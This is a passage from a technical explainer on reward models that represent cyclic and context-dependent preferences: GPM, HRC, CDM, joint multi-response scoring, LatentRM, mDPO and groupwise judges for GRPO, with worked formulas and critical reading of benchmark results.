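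## How can a model represent cycles without comparing every pair?

Pair preference models, which read two responses together and predict the winner, can represent cycles, but comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many responses. A newer method reads each response once, as an ordinary reward model does, and gives it a short list of numbers instead of a single score.

### Reading both responses together

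PairRM, a pair preference model by Jiang and colleagues, takes the prompt and two responses as a single text, with markers between them. A final layer turns the network's state at the last token into a prediction. Munos and colleagues trained a similar model to compare summaries. Its input contains an instruction to act as an expert rater, the source text, and two summaries, and ends where the answer should go. The model's output for one chosen token serves as the log odds that the first summary is better.

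A model that judges each pair separately can predict a cycle. But it needs one call per pair, so 10 responses need 45 calls and 64 need 2,016, and each call reads two responses. A knockout tournament would find a winner among 10 responses in 9 calls, but the result can depend on how the responses are paired. In a three-way cycle, whichever response sits out the first round wins.

The order of the two responses also affects the prediction because, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* explains, a language model does not handle position symmetrically. Shuffling the responses during training reduces this effect but does not remove it. Developers can cancel it by running both orders and averaging the log odds. If the model gives A a 77% chance when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, averaging the log odds gives 62%. Running both orders doubles the number of calls, to 90 for 10 responses.

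### One vector per response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), which avoids both problems. GPM gives each response a vector, called a preference embedding, and calculates the preference between any two responses from their vectors.

In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, (a, b), so we can draw it as an arrow on a flat surface. A fixed matrix R turns (a, b) into (−b, a), which is the same arrow rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The score of response i over response j is the dot product of i's rotated arrow with j's original one:

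s(i over j) = (R v_i) · v_j = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

The logistic function σ then converts this score into a preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The score is positive if j's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Arrows can therefore form a cycle by going all the way round. In rock-paper-scissors, they are 120 degrees apart:

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
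| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | Scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | Rock |

Rotating rock's arrow gives (0, 1), and its dot product with the scissors arrow is 0.87. The other two winning matchups have the same score. A score of 0.87 gives a 70% chance of winning, which is too low because rock always beats scissors. Arrows of length one can't produce a score above 1, which gives a 73% chance, so GPM multiplies the score by a scale. A scale of 3 raises the score to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

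GPM calculates the scale from the prompt alone. It can therefore make more confident predictions for a question with a right answer than for a request for a poem, but it must use the same scale for every pair of responses to one prompt.

Longer vectors work the same way. A vector of eight numbers consists of four pairs, and R rotates each pair separately. The total score adds up the four results, each with its own scale:

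s(i over j) = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + λ₃s₃ + λ₄s₄

The GPM researchers suggest that different pairs of numbers could represent different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness or style. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on that assumption. But predicting preferences correctly doesn't guarantee that the pairs have such meanings. If two pairs have the same scale for every prompt, their numbers can be mixed together without changing any prediction.

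Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The predictions for A over B and B over A therefore always add up to 100%, and the order of the responses has no effect because the network reads each one separately. Using a fixed matrix doesn't make the model less general, because any skew-symmetric matrix that preserves the length of vectors is provably the same set of rotations in different coordinates, and the network can learn those coordinates as part of the vectors.

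For 10 responses, the network runs 10 times instead of 45 or 90. There are still 45 scores to calculate, but each takes only a few multiplications. The disadvantage is that the network never processes two responses together. If two solutions to a mathematics problem differ in one line, a pair preference model can compare them to locate that line, while GPM has to process each solution without access to the other.

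### Where Bradley-Terry fits in

If every response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its Bradley-Terry score, the formula gives:

s(i over j) = r_i × 1 − 1 × r_j = r_i − r_j

In the Bradley-Terry model, all the arrows end on the same horizontal line above the origin, so they span less than half a turn and can't form a cycle. Their order along the line is the ranking.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* therefore describes Bradley-Terry as a special case of GPM. However, the version used for its main results stretches or shrinks every vector to length one, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. With two numbers per response, this breaks the equivalence. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their arrows must be separated by equal angles α, and the scale must satisfy two equations:

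scale × sin α = 1 and scale × sin 2α = 2

No scale satisfies both exactly, because sin 2α is less than twice sin α for angles between 0 and 180 degrees, but a large scale comes close. At a scale of 10, the score of A over C is 1.99 instead of 2.

With four or more numbers per response, Bradley-Terry is again an exact special case for any bounded range of scores. The first pair of numbers is a shrunken copy of (r, 1), and the scale on that pair reverses the shrinking. The second pair makes up the remaining length, and it adds nothing to any score if it points in the same direction for every response.

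Normalisation therefore barely limits what the model can represent, but it does affect how to read the experiments. The paper's results list the Bradley-Terry model as GPM with an embedding of one number, but a normalised embedding of one number could only be 1 or −1. The two models differ in several ways besides their ability to represent cycles.

### Preferences as a ranking plus a rotation

Umer and colleagues trace the formula to Peter Fishburn's work in the early 1980s on skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a theory of choice that doesn't assume transitivity. "Bilinear" means the score is linear in each of the two options. Fishburn applied the theory to lotteries, and Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard adapted it to sets of items in *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets* (2024).

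In one example from Gilbert and colleagues, a child is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. She prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without, but is still indifferent between the pony and the bicycle with a bell. If each present had a single value, both bicycles would be worth the same as the pony, and so the same as each other. They give the pony and the bicycle a value of 5 each and the bell a value of 1, then subtract 1 whenever a present with a bell is compared with a pony. The bicycle with a bell now beats the plain one by 1 and ties with the pony.

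This example combines ordinary scores with a correction that depends on both options. A model of this kind can provably reproduce any pattern of preferences between sets, but the exact construction may need parameters for every subset of the items, and twenty items have more than a million subsets.

Game theorists found the same geometry when they studied which strategies or players beat which. Balduzzi and colleagues called the two-number version the disc game, and Bertrand and colleagues later proposed a "disc decomposition" as an alternative to Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues also showed that any table of such scores splits into a transitive part, which comes from one number per option, and a cyclic part, which averages zero for every option. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this result.

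The annotators in the first section provide an example. They preferred A to B by 73 to 27, B to C by 73 to 27, and A to C by 60 to 40. The transitive part comes from each response's average log odds against all three responses, where the comparison with itself counts as zero. These averages are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C.

| Pair | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
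| A over B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 0.41 | 0.94 | −0.53 |

In the cyclic part alone, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors. The name is misleading because this part covers every departure from the multiplication rule for odds, even when the preferences contain no cycle, as with these annotators. GPM can reproduce all three splits with arrows at 0, 78 and 157 degrees and a scale of 1.02.

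*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also mentions research by Czarnecki and colleagues on real games, such as Go and StarCraft II, which suggests that the transitive part is strong and the cyclic part gradually shrinks. If preferences between responses have a similar structure, a few extra numbers might capture most of what a single score misses.

### How many dimensions are enough?

The main theorem in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* is that GPM can represent any set of pairwise preferences if the vectors have enough dimensions. The proof starts with a table of the log odds for all pairs. The log odds of A over B are minus those of B over A, so the table is skew-symmetric, and any such table can be broken down into separate two-dimensional rotations of different strengths. The strengths become the scales, and each response's position in the rotations becomes its vector.

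If the vectors can have any length, a model can represent any pattern among n responses with at most n numbers per response when n is even, and at most n − 1 when n is odd. The researchers' largest embeddings have eight numbers, so they can represent any pattern among nine responses, but not among many more. The following table lists how many independent quantities each model can adjust under the same condition.

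| Responses | Preference probabilities | Bradley-Terry | GPM, two numbers | GPM, eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 15 | 36 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 57 | 204 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 197 | 764 |

A prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, so no fixed vector length can represent every possible pattern of preferences. Real preferences are probably much simpler than the worst case. Umer and colleagues found that the benefit for their trained policies levelled off at vectors of six numbers, which they attribute to the training data. The theorem also shows only that suitable vectors exist for a given list of responses, not that a network can learn to calculate them from the text, let alone for responses it has never seen.

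Two numbers per response are too few for some simple patterns. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (2021) shows that a two-number model can represent a pattern of wins and losses only if the pattern is locally transitive. This means that, for each response, the responses it beats contain no cycle, and neither do the responses that beat it. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a Condorcet winner, W, beats all three, as in the example from Liu, Long and colleagues. W can beat only responses whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. But if all three arrows lie within that half turn, the one closest to W's beats the other two, so A, B and C can't form a cycle.

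Two numbers per response can represent only 48 of the 64 possible patterns of wins and losses among four responses, assuming no ties. In 8 of the other 16, one response beats all three members of a cycle, and in the remaining 8, one response loses to all three.

With four numbers per response, the first pair can represent the cycle and the second can represent W's advantage. For example, each response in the cycle can divide its length equally between the two pairs, while W uses only the second. If both scales are 3, W then beats each of the others 89% of the time, and each response in the cycle beats the next 79% of the time.

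Huang and colleagues prove that four numbers or more can represent some such combinations, but that for any fixed length there are cyclic patterns to which no dominant response can be added. They argue that the cycles can use up the space needed for the ranking. Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score to GPM's formula:

s(i over j) = r_i − r_j + (cyclic score of i over j)

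The cyclic score has a limited range, so a response with a high enough r beats everything else, regardless of the cycles. This adds only one number per response. In Huang and colleagues' implementation, however, r is also bounded, which limits the advantage it can give. The two parts fully separate ranking from rotation only if the vectors average zero. They assume this by supposing that the vectors spread evenly in all directions. If the network puts most of the vectors on one side, the "cyclic" part will contain some of the ranking.

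Like pair preference models, GPM and HRC can't represent context effects, however long their vectors are, because they compare two responses without taking the others into account. They also don't predict choices among three or more responses. For example, near-copies of a response will have similar vectors and roughly even odds against one another, but the formula doesn't specify how annotators would split their votes if they saw all the copies together.

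### Cycles made by switching criteria

GPM's ability to learn cycles was tested on four datasets built from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Three responses to the same prompt can form a cycle if the criterion changes from one pair to the next. For example, A is rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for helpfulness, and C higher than A for honesty.

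Honesty alone ranks the responses C, A, B, with no cycle. The cycle appears because the researchers compared B and C by helpfulness instead. Any two criteria that disagree about a pair can produce a cycle this way, even if each ranks all the responses consistently.

Each dataset contained between 216 and 363 examples. Both kinds of model started from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, and were trained for 50 passes through the data.

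| Criteria used in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is fair for the third dataset but not for the other three. Any ranking agrees with one or two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a model with one score per response can reach at most 67% accuracy, and random rankings average 50%. On those three datasets, the Bradley-Terry models scored about 62%, much closer to their maximum than to chance. Accuracy is also an odd measure for them, because when the preferences in a cycle are equally strong, log-loss is lowest if all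 three scores are equal. Small gaps left over from training then determine which preferences count as correct.

GPM's perfect accuracy confirms that a network can learn vectors that represent a cycle. But the test used different comparison pairs from the same dataset as training, so it doesn't show that GPM can predict cycles for new prompts. The prompts also didn't state which criterion applied to each comparison, which is the hidden context problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. With the criterion in the prompt, an ordinary reward model could have given B a low score for honesty and a high one for helpfulness, without needing to represent a cycle.

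The researchers also argue that cycles occur in UltraFeedback without any change of criterion. Their first example is a prompt about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center, with these ratings for three responses:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The paper claims that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria, and higher than A on two and lower on one. By these ratings, C is the best response. The argument for the cycle is that some evaluators might prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others might prefer C to A because C is thorough. Each preference is plausible, but the paper reports no votes to show that most people hold all three. In the second example, the supposed cycle has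 A beating B, although B is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

### Why does accuracy improve on ordinary pairs?

The stronger practical evidence for GPM comes from RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models and GPMs on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, after removing overlap with the benchmark. The table shows the embedding length that gave each language model its best average, six numbers for Gemma-2B-it and eight for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

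| Category | Gemma, Bradley-Terry | Gemma, GPM | Llama, Bradley-Terry | Llama, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.32% | 79.61% | 88.55% | 93.58% |
| Chat-Hard | 63.37% | 75.66% | 85.75% | 87.50% |
| Safety | 85.68% | 85.27% | 91.49% | 91.08% |
| Reasoning | 83.04% | 88.61% | 96.47% | 95.44% |
| Average | 74.85% | 82.29% | 90.56% | 91.90% |

GPM eliminated about 30% of Gemma's errors and 14% of Llama's. Most of the improvement came with the first two numbers, which alone raised Gemma's average to 80.33% and Llama's to 91.37%.

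Cycles seem unlikely to explain this. Each test item is a single pair, so a model with one score per response could match the whole answer key, as it could on the video benchmark with its cycles removed.

Cycles could still matter indirectly. Suppose that, across many prompts, annotators tend to prefer detailed answers to cautious ones, cautious answers to concise ones, and concise answers to detailed ones. No scores based on these styles alone could fit all three tendencies, so a Bradley-Terry model might learn a compromise that misjudges new pairs. GPM could learn all three. This would improve its accuracy on a benchmark of separate pairs only if the training data and the benchmark contained the same cyclic tendencies, which the researchers don't show.

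Differences in training are a simpler explanation. GPM's loss divides the score by 0.1, a value the researchers chose using validation data, so a change in the score changes the predicted log odds by ten times as much. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such factor. GPM also has the scale that depends on the prompt, and its vectors have a fixed length, which may prevent extreme scores.

GPM still reached 80.98% with Gemma when it used two numbers per response and neither of the last two features, so neither feature is needed for most of the gain. That leaves the factor of ten and the second number as the main candidate explanations. The second number makes cycles possible, but it also gives the network another way to fit ordinary preferences, since it can make a response's score count for more or less in its comparisons.

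With Llama, the gain is small enough that training details could explain it. The 16 versions of GPM in the same tests, with vectors of two to eight numbers, averaged 91.03% accuracy. That is less than half a percentage point above Bradley-Terry, and three versions did worse than Bradley-Terry. With Gemma, all 16 beat Bradley-Terry by more than five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

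The Llama baseline was also weaker than it could have been. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the training data, reports 92.5% for its own Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than the best GPM's score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists an updated version of that model at 93.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the original Skywork model may have benefited from training examples that overlapped with RewardBench, and its training settings may have been different. Still, it scores 1.9 points above the Llama baseline, a larger gap than the 1.3 points between GPM and that baseline. *Skywork-Reward* also compared several loss functions and found that the Bradley-Terry loss had the best average accuracy.

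Huang and colleagues report that HRC beats both Bradley-Terry and GPM on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, citing, for example, a 1.23% improvement with Gemma-2B-it. They emphasise its results in the Ties category as evidence that it handles preferences that aren't strict. But ties don't require a cyclic component either, since two equal scores already represent a tie.

To test how much of the improvement comes from representing cycles, researchers could retrain the two-number GPM with the second number required to be positive. All the arrows would then lie within half a turn, so the model couldn't represent a cycle, but the loss, the scale and the number of parameters would stay the same. If it still scored about 80% with Gemma, something other than cycles would have to explain most of the improvement.

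## How can one model score several responses together?

A model that compares two responses at a time can't predict how a third response changes the choice between them. To predict this, a model has to let each response's utility depend on the other responses in the set. Choice theory has a fairly simple model of this kind, which shows what a reward model would have to learn.

### Adding the influence of the other options

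Seshadri and colleagues begin with a model that gives every option a separate utility for every set it could appear in. They split this utility into the option's own value, an effect from each other option in the set, an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. The own values alone give Luce's formula. Adding the effects of single options and ignoring the rest gives their context-dependent random utility model (CDM):

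V(x in S) = sum of u(x, z) over every other option z in S

P(x from S) = exp(V(x in S)) / sum of exp(V(k in S)) over all k in S

Here u(x, z) is the effect that the presence of z has on the utility of x. An option's own value needs no separate term because the u values can absorb it. In one of their examples, the effects are:

| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's utility | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
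| On B's utility | 2.78 | – | −3.48 |
| On C's utility | 2.78 | −3.48 | – |

When only A and B are available, their utilities are 0.69 and 2.78, so A gets 11% of choices and B gets 89%. Adding C raises A's utility to 1.39 and lowers B's to −0.69. Now A gets 80% of choices, and B and C get 10% each. In a population of people with fixed rankings, adding an option can't increase A's share.

For ten options, Luce's formula has 9 free parameters, the CDM has 89 and the fully general model has 4,097. For three options, the CDM and the general model both have five, so the CDM can reproduce any pattern of choices. Its assumption that effects add up limits what it can reproduce only when there are four or more options.

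A low-rank version of the CDM needs fewer parameters. It gives each option two short vectors, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them, and u(x, z) is the dot product of x's first vector and z's second. If each vector is a single number, the model predicts pairs with the two-number GPM formula, without the scale. The CDM therefore extends that kind of model to larger sets, but pairwise data don't determine the extension, because adding the same amount to u(x, z) and u(z, x) can change the predictions for three options without changing any pairwise prediction.

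Fitting the CDM to pairs alone can produce a context effect that isn't in the data. Seshadri and colleagues show that a small penalty on large parameters makes each u equal to half the log odds for its pair. If the pairs fit Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, the odds of A over B are 2.72 to 1 without C, but the fitted model predicts 4.48 to 1 with C, even though the data include no choices among three options.

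In the San Francisco travel surveys, the low-rank CDM predicted held-out choices better than both Luce's formula and mixtures of Luce models, in which each component can represent a group of travellers with its own tastes. This makes disagreement between travellers a less likely explanation for the violations of Luce's condition, though a mixture with more groups might have fitted better.

The CDM also did better on 3,355 sets of three nature photographs, where people picked the photo least like the other two. The answer in this task depends on the other photos by design. A beach is the odd one out next to two mountains, but not next to another beach and a mountain. The result shows that the model can learn such dependence, but it doesn't show that people's preferences also depend on the other options.

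A travel survey offers the same few options thousands of times, but a language model writes new responses to every prompt. A reward model therefore has to estimate how one response influences another from the text of the responses.

### Reading all the responses in one pass

Yang and colleagues built a reward model that can do this, for questions about images and videos as well as text. It scores a set of responses in three steps:

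1. Join the prompt and all the responses into one sequence, with a separator token between responses.
2. Run the network over the sequence once.
3. Take the network's internal state at the last token of each response, and convert it to a score with a small two-layer network.

Training uses cross-entropy on the best response:

loss = −log [exp(r(best)) / sum of exp(r(k)) over all k in the set]

The expression inside the logarithm, known as a softmax, is the Plackett-Luce probability of choosing the best response. With fixed scores, it obeys Luce's condition, so the model can violate the condition only because the scores can change with the set. To reproduce the CDM example, the model would give A and B scores of 0.69 and 2.78 when they are the only two responses, and 1.39 and −0.69 when C is also present.

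With two responses, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. The model still isn't a Bradley-Terry model, because A's score can depend on whether it is scored with B or with C. Scoring the three pairs in separate passes can therefore produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scoring A, B and C in a single pass always gives a ranking, because each response gets only one score.

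### How the order affects the scores

The network uses a causal mask, so it processes each token using only the tokens before it. The first response's score therefore depends only on the prompt and that response, as in an ordinary reward model. Only the last response's score can depend on the whole set.

With two responses, this doesn't limit the model in principle, because it can set the second score as far above or below the first as the comparison requires. But with three, the first two scores are fixed before the network reaches the third response. If the order is A, B, C, the model gives A and B the same scores as it would without C, so it can't reproduce the reversal in the CDM example. Suppose half the choices in the training data are between A and B and half are among A, B and C, always in that order. The best fit gives B a 52% chance of being chosen over A whether or not C is present,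 but the correct figures are 89% without C and 11% with it. The model can reproduce the whole example only if A comes last, because B and C are evenly matched whether or not A is present.

Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses in each training example. If the best response tended to come first in the data, a model trained without shuffling could learn to favour the first position. Shuffling removes that pattern, but the first response's score still can't depend on later responses, so the scores for a set can change with its order. Yang and colleagues don't report how much they change. A developer could average the scores over several orders, which would take one pass per order.

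Tests of other judges show how large order effects can be. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a pairwise judge called RRM-7B was 75.8% accurate on one benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6% accurate with the order reversed. The average, 52.7%, is little better than guessing. The paper's own judge, trained with the order randomised, was much more stable, but it also differs from RRM-7B in other ways, so the randomisation may not be the only cause.

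Larger sets can make the problem worse. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) gave a language model eight possible database queries in two different orders and asked it to select one. It selected the same query both times in 19.0% of cases, compared with 12.6% for random selection. Combining judgements from several orders raised the rate to 29.0%. This model didn't use separately trained scores like those of Yang and colleagues, so the figures don't apply directly to their method, but they are a good reason to test for order effects.

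Other researchers train or design models to resist order effects. *R³-SQL* (2026) gives its ranker a reward of 1 for a correct decision and another 0.5 if the decision is still correct after the two responses swap places. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) changes the attention mask and position numbering in a system that recommends films and books, which makes its rankings almost independent of order. A mask that hid the responses from one another would also remove order effects, but the model would go back to scoring each response separately.

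### Does joint scoring improve accuracy?

Yang and colleagues compared joint scoring with separate Bradley-Terry scoring on the same 73,000 training examples. They used two language models that can process images and video, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. In four of their six benchmarks, the model must pick the better of two responses, and in the other two it must pick the best of four.

| Model and scoring | Average, pairs | Average, best of four | Average, all six |
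|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B, joint | 72.3% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Molmo2-4B, separate | 61.3% | 39.4% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | 71.1% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | 72.0% | 45.1% | 63.0% |

With Qwen3-VL, separate scoring did better on three of the four pairwise tests, by 2 to 4 points. Joint scoring did better on the fourth and on both best-of-four tests. The best-of-four results support joint scoring more consistently than the pairwise results do, with gains of 10 points for Molmo2 and 8 for Qwen3-VL.

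The large overall gain with Molmo2 is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Without any reward-model training, Molmo2-4B averaged 59.7% on the same benchmarks when prompted to compare responses, so training it to score them separately made it worse. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 63.5%, slightly above the version trained to score responses separately and 1.6 points below the version trained to score them jointly. Training the joint Molmo2 model on the full 436,000 examples raised its average to 71.2%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 prompted as a judge.

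A likely explanation for these gains is that the other responses help the model judge quality. For example, if two responses disagree about the colour of a car in a video, the disagreement indicates what to check. The gains can't come from representing cycles or context effects. Both best-of-four benchmarks take their four responses from a longer ranking, so one fixed score per response could match every correct choice.

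The joint model also differs from the baseline in two ways, since it reads the responses together and uses a different loss. The two losses are identical for examples with two responses, but 35% of the examples in the full training collection have more than two. A fairer baseline would score each response separately but use the same cross-entropy loss, training on the best response in each set. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading the responses together.

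Yang and colleagues compared two losses for the joint model across six benchmarks. Cross-entropy averaged 64.8%, and the Plackett-Luce loss, which uses the whole ranking, averaged 63.8%. They suggest that training the model to identify the best response works better than training it to predict the complete order. But most of the difference comes from one benchmark, where cross-entropy was 6.2 points better. On the other five, cross-entropy averaged 65.3% and Plackett-Luce averaged 65.4%.

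One reason to prefer complete rankings is that they avoid a problem Xu and colleagues describe, in which near-copies of a popular response split its votes and a less popular one comes first. A model that reads the responses together but is trained on annotators' favourites would still score the less popular response highest, because that response does get the most votes in the set.

### How much computation does it save?

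Separate scoring processes the prompt again for every response, while joint scoring processes it once. With four responses, Yang and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 3.9 times for video questions and about 2 times for image questions. The saving depends on how long the prompt is compared with the responses:

| Prompt | Each response | Four separate passes | One joint pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
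| 12,000 tokens (a video) | 200 tokens | 48,800 tokens | 12,800 tokens | 3.8 |
| 200 tokens (a short question) | 500 tokens | 2,800 tokens | 2,200 tokens | 1.3 |

Joint scoring saves little on short text questions with long answers, because the saving comes from processing the prompt once instead of once per response. Separate scoring can also avoid most of that repeated work. Under a causal mask, the network's internal states for the prompt don't depend on what comes after it, so a developer can store and reuse them for each response. Joint scoring would show a smaller speed-up over this version than over separate scoring that reprocesses the prompt each time.

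The time for a joint pass stayed almost constant up to 16 responses, but Yang and colleagues tested accuracy only up to four. Adding a constant to every score in a set doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't make scores from different passes comparable. Choosing the best of 64 responses four at a time would therefore take several rounds. The lack of a shared scale matters less for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score, and Yang and colleagues used their model to train a policy with GRPO.

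### Writing an evaluation before scoring

If a model reads all the responses before producing any scores, every score can depend on the whole set. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward model, called LatentRM. A language model reads the prompt and all the responses, then writes a set of criteria, and an evaluation and a score out of ten for each response. A second network, which starts as a copy of the first, reads all of this text and produces a number at the position just before each written score, which serves as the reward in place of the written score.

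The second network learns from human or AI rankings, using the Plackett-Luce loss. For each set of responses, the first model samples eight evaluations. Training reinforces those that lead the second network to assign a higher probability to the correct ranking. The written scores don't have to be right, as long as the evaluation helps the second network rank the responses correctly.

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with other reward models built on the same language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which includes pairs of responses that differ subtly in content, and PPE Correctness, which has difficult prompts that require reasoning.

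| Model | Scores responses | Writes an evaluation | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Separately | No | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted judge, no further training | Together | Yes | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Judge trained to rank by written scores | Together | Yes | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | Together | Yes | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The Plackett-Luce loss doesn't explain LatentRM's advantage over the ordinary reward model, because both used it. Unlike the ordinary model, LatentRM writes an evaluation and reads the responses together, and the results suggest that the evaluation matters more. On RM-Bench's mathematics problems, LatentRM's accuracy was 90.9% and the ordinary model's was 71.1%, but the prompted judge reached 85.0% without further training. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, LatentRM scored 55.4%, below the ordinary model's 64.1%.

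Lee and colleagues also measured the log-likelihood of held-out rankings, which tests the predicted probabilities as well as the order. LatentRM improved it by 0.31 per ranking in mathematics but by only 0.09 for general instructions, where taste plays a larger part. If LatentRM helped mainly by capturing how preferences depend on the set of responses being compared, we would expect a larger gain for general instructions than for mathematics. Testing a version that wrote an evaluation of each response separately would check this explanation more directly.

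A variant of LatentRM that rewarded the first model for accurate written scores reached 81.7% and 71.9% on the two benchmarks. Each model had only one training run, so the differences of 1.1 and 0.2 points are weak evidence that LatentRM's way of training the evaluations is better. Lee and colleagues also allow up to 8,192 tokens for each written evaluation, which loses the speed advantage of scoring all the responses in a single pass.

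### Preferences about whole sets

Some preferences are about a set of responses and can't be assigned to any one of them. If people ask a language model for a random digit, 3 is no better an answer than 7, but a model that always answers 7 has failed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, train models on comparisons between groups of responses to the same prompt. Their method mDPO extends DPO by giving each group the average of its members' scores:

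score(G) = average over responses in G of β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

P(G over H) = σ(score(G) − score(H))

This formula compares groups, but it can't represent a preference for variety. Suppose people prefer the group {3, 7} to both {3, 3} and {7, 7}. Because the formula averages individual scores, the first preference requires 7 to score higher than 3 and the second requires the opposite, so no set of scores can produce both.

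Training on such comparisons can still make a model's output more varied. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on pictures of people in different occupations. Each preferred group had six images that covered two genders and three races. The rejected images came from the original generator, which mostly produced one kind of person, so training made that kind less likely and the others more likely.

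| Training | Gender diversity | Race diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitating the preferred images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO, one image against one | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, six images against six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

The diversity score is the probability that two images drawn at random from a generator's output for an occupation show people of different genders or races. It can't exceed 0.5 for two genders or 0.667 for three races. Comparing groups gave the best results, but imitating the balanced images achieved most of the improvement without any comparisons.

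Comparing groups of responses can also make the labels less noisy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled every response from Llama 3 70B as better than every response from the smaller Llama 3 8B, which is true on average but not in every case. If the larger model's response were better 60% of the time and quality were normally distributed, the average of five of its responses would beat the average of five from the smaller model 71% of the time. With these labels, training on groups worked better than training on single responses. When GPT-4o judged each comparison instead, groups had no clear advantage, so the benefit in this experiment came from reducing label noise rather than from representing preferences about sets.

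A model can represent a preference for variety only if a response's contribution to the total score depends on what else is in the set. In the customer-service tool that suggests two replies, 60% of agents want to offer a refund and 40% want to ask for more information. Each reply could score the percentage of agents who want it and don't already have a suitable reply. The first refund offer scores 60, a second refund offer scores 0, and a request for information scores 40. Two refund offers total 60, while one reply of each type totals 100 in either order.

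A joint reward model with a causal mask could learn these scores, because each score depends only on the replies before it. But the training data would have to compare whole sets. Yang and colleagues' cross-entropy loss uses only which reply in a set is best, and that doesn't show whether the second refund adds anything.

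## How do language-model judges rank a whole group of responses?

A language model can judge responses by writing its verdict as text, without a separate scoring layer. A groupwise judge reads several responses to a prompt together and either ranks them or scores each one. Such judges suit GRPO, which already samples responses in groups.

### Why GRPO needs a correct order

GRPO makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If a judge scores a bad response above a good one, training can make the bad one more likely or the good one less likely. The policy learns nothing from a group if the judge gives every response in it the same score.

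*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how both problems arise when judges score translations one at a time. In one example, a Chinese notice offers a discount of literally "seven-five", which means customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave both "75% off" and "25% off" 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it read them together, it scored "75% off" at 1 and "25% off", the correct translation, at 10. Across seven datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations when it scored them separately and to 22–40% when it read them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

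But false differences also do harm, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If three responses in a group of four are tied and the fourth scores higher, the fourth's normalised reward is 1.73 whether it leads by nine points or by a tenth of a point. A tiny false difference between equally good responses therefore affects training as much as a large, real one. This is a good reason to let judges score responses as tied.

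### Four ways to judge eight responses

| Method | Calls to the judge | Responses read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 8 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 56 |
| Rank the whole group in one reading | 1 | 8 |
| Run a knockout tournament in pairs | 7 | 14 |

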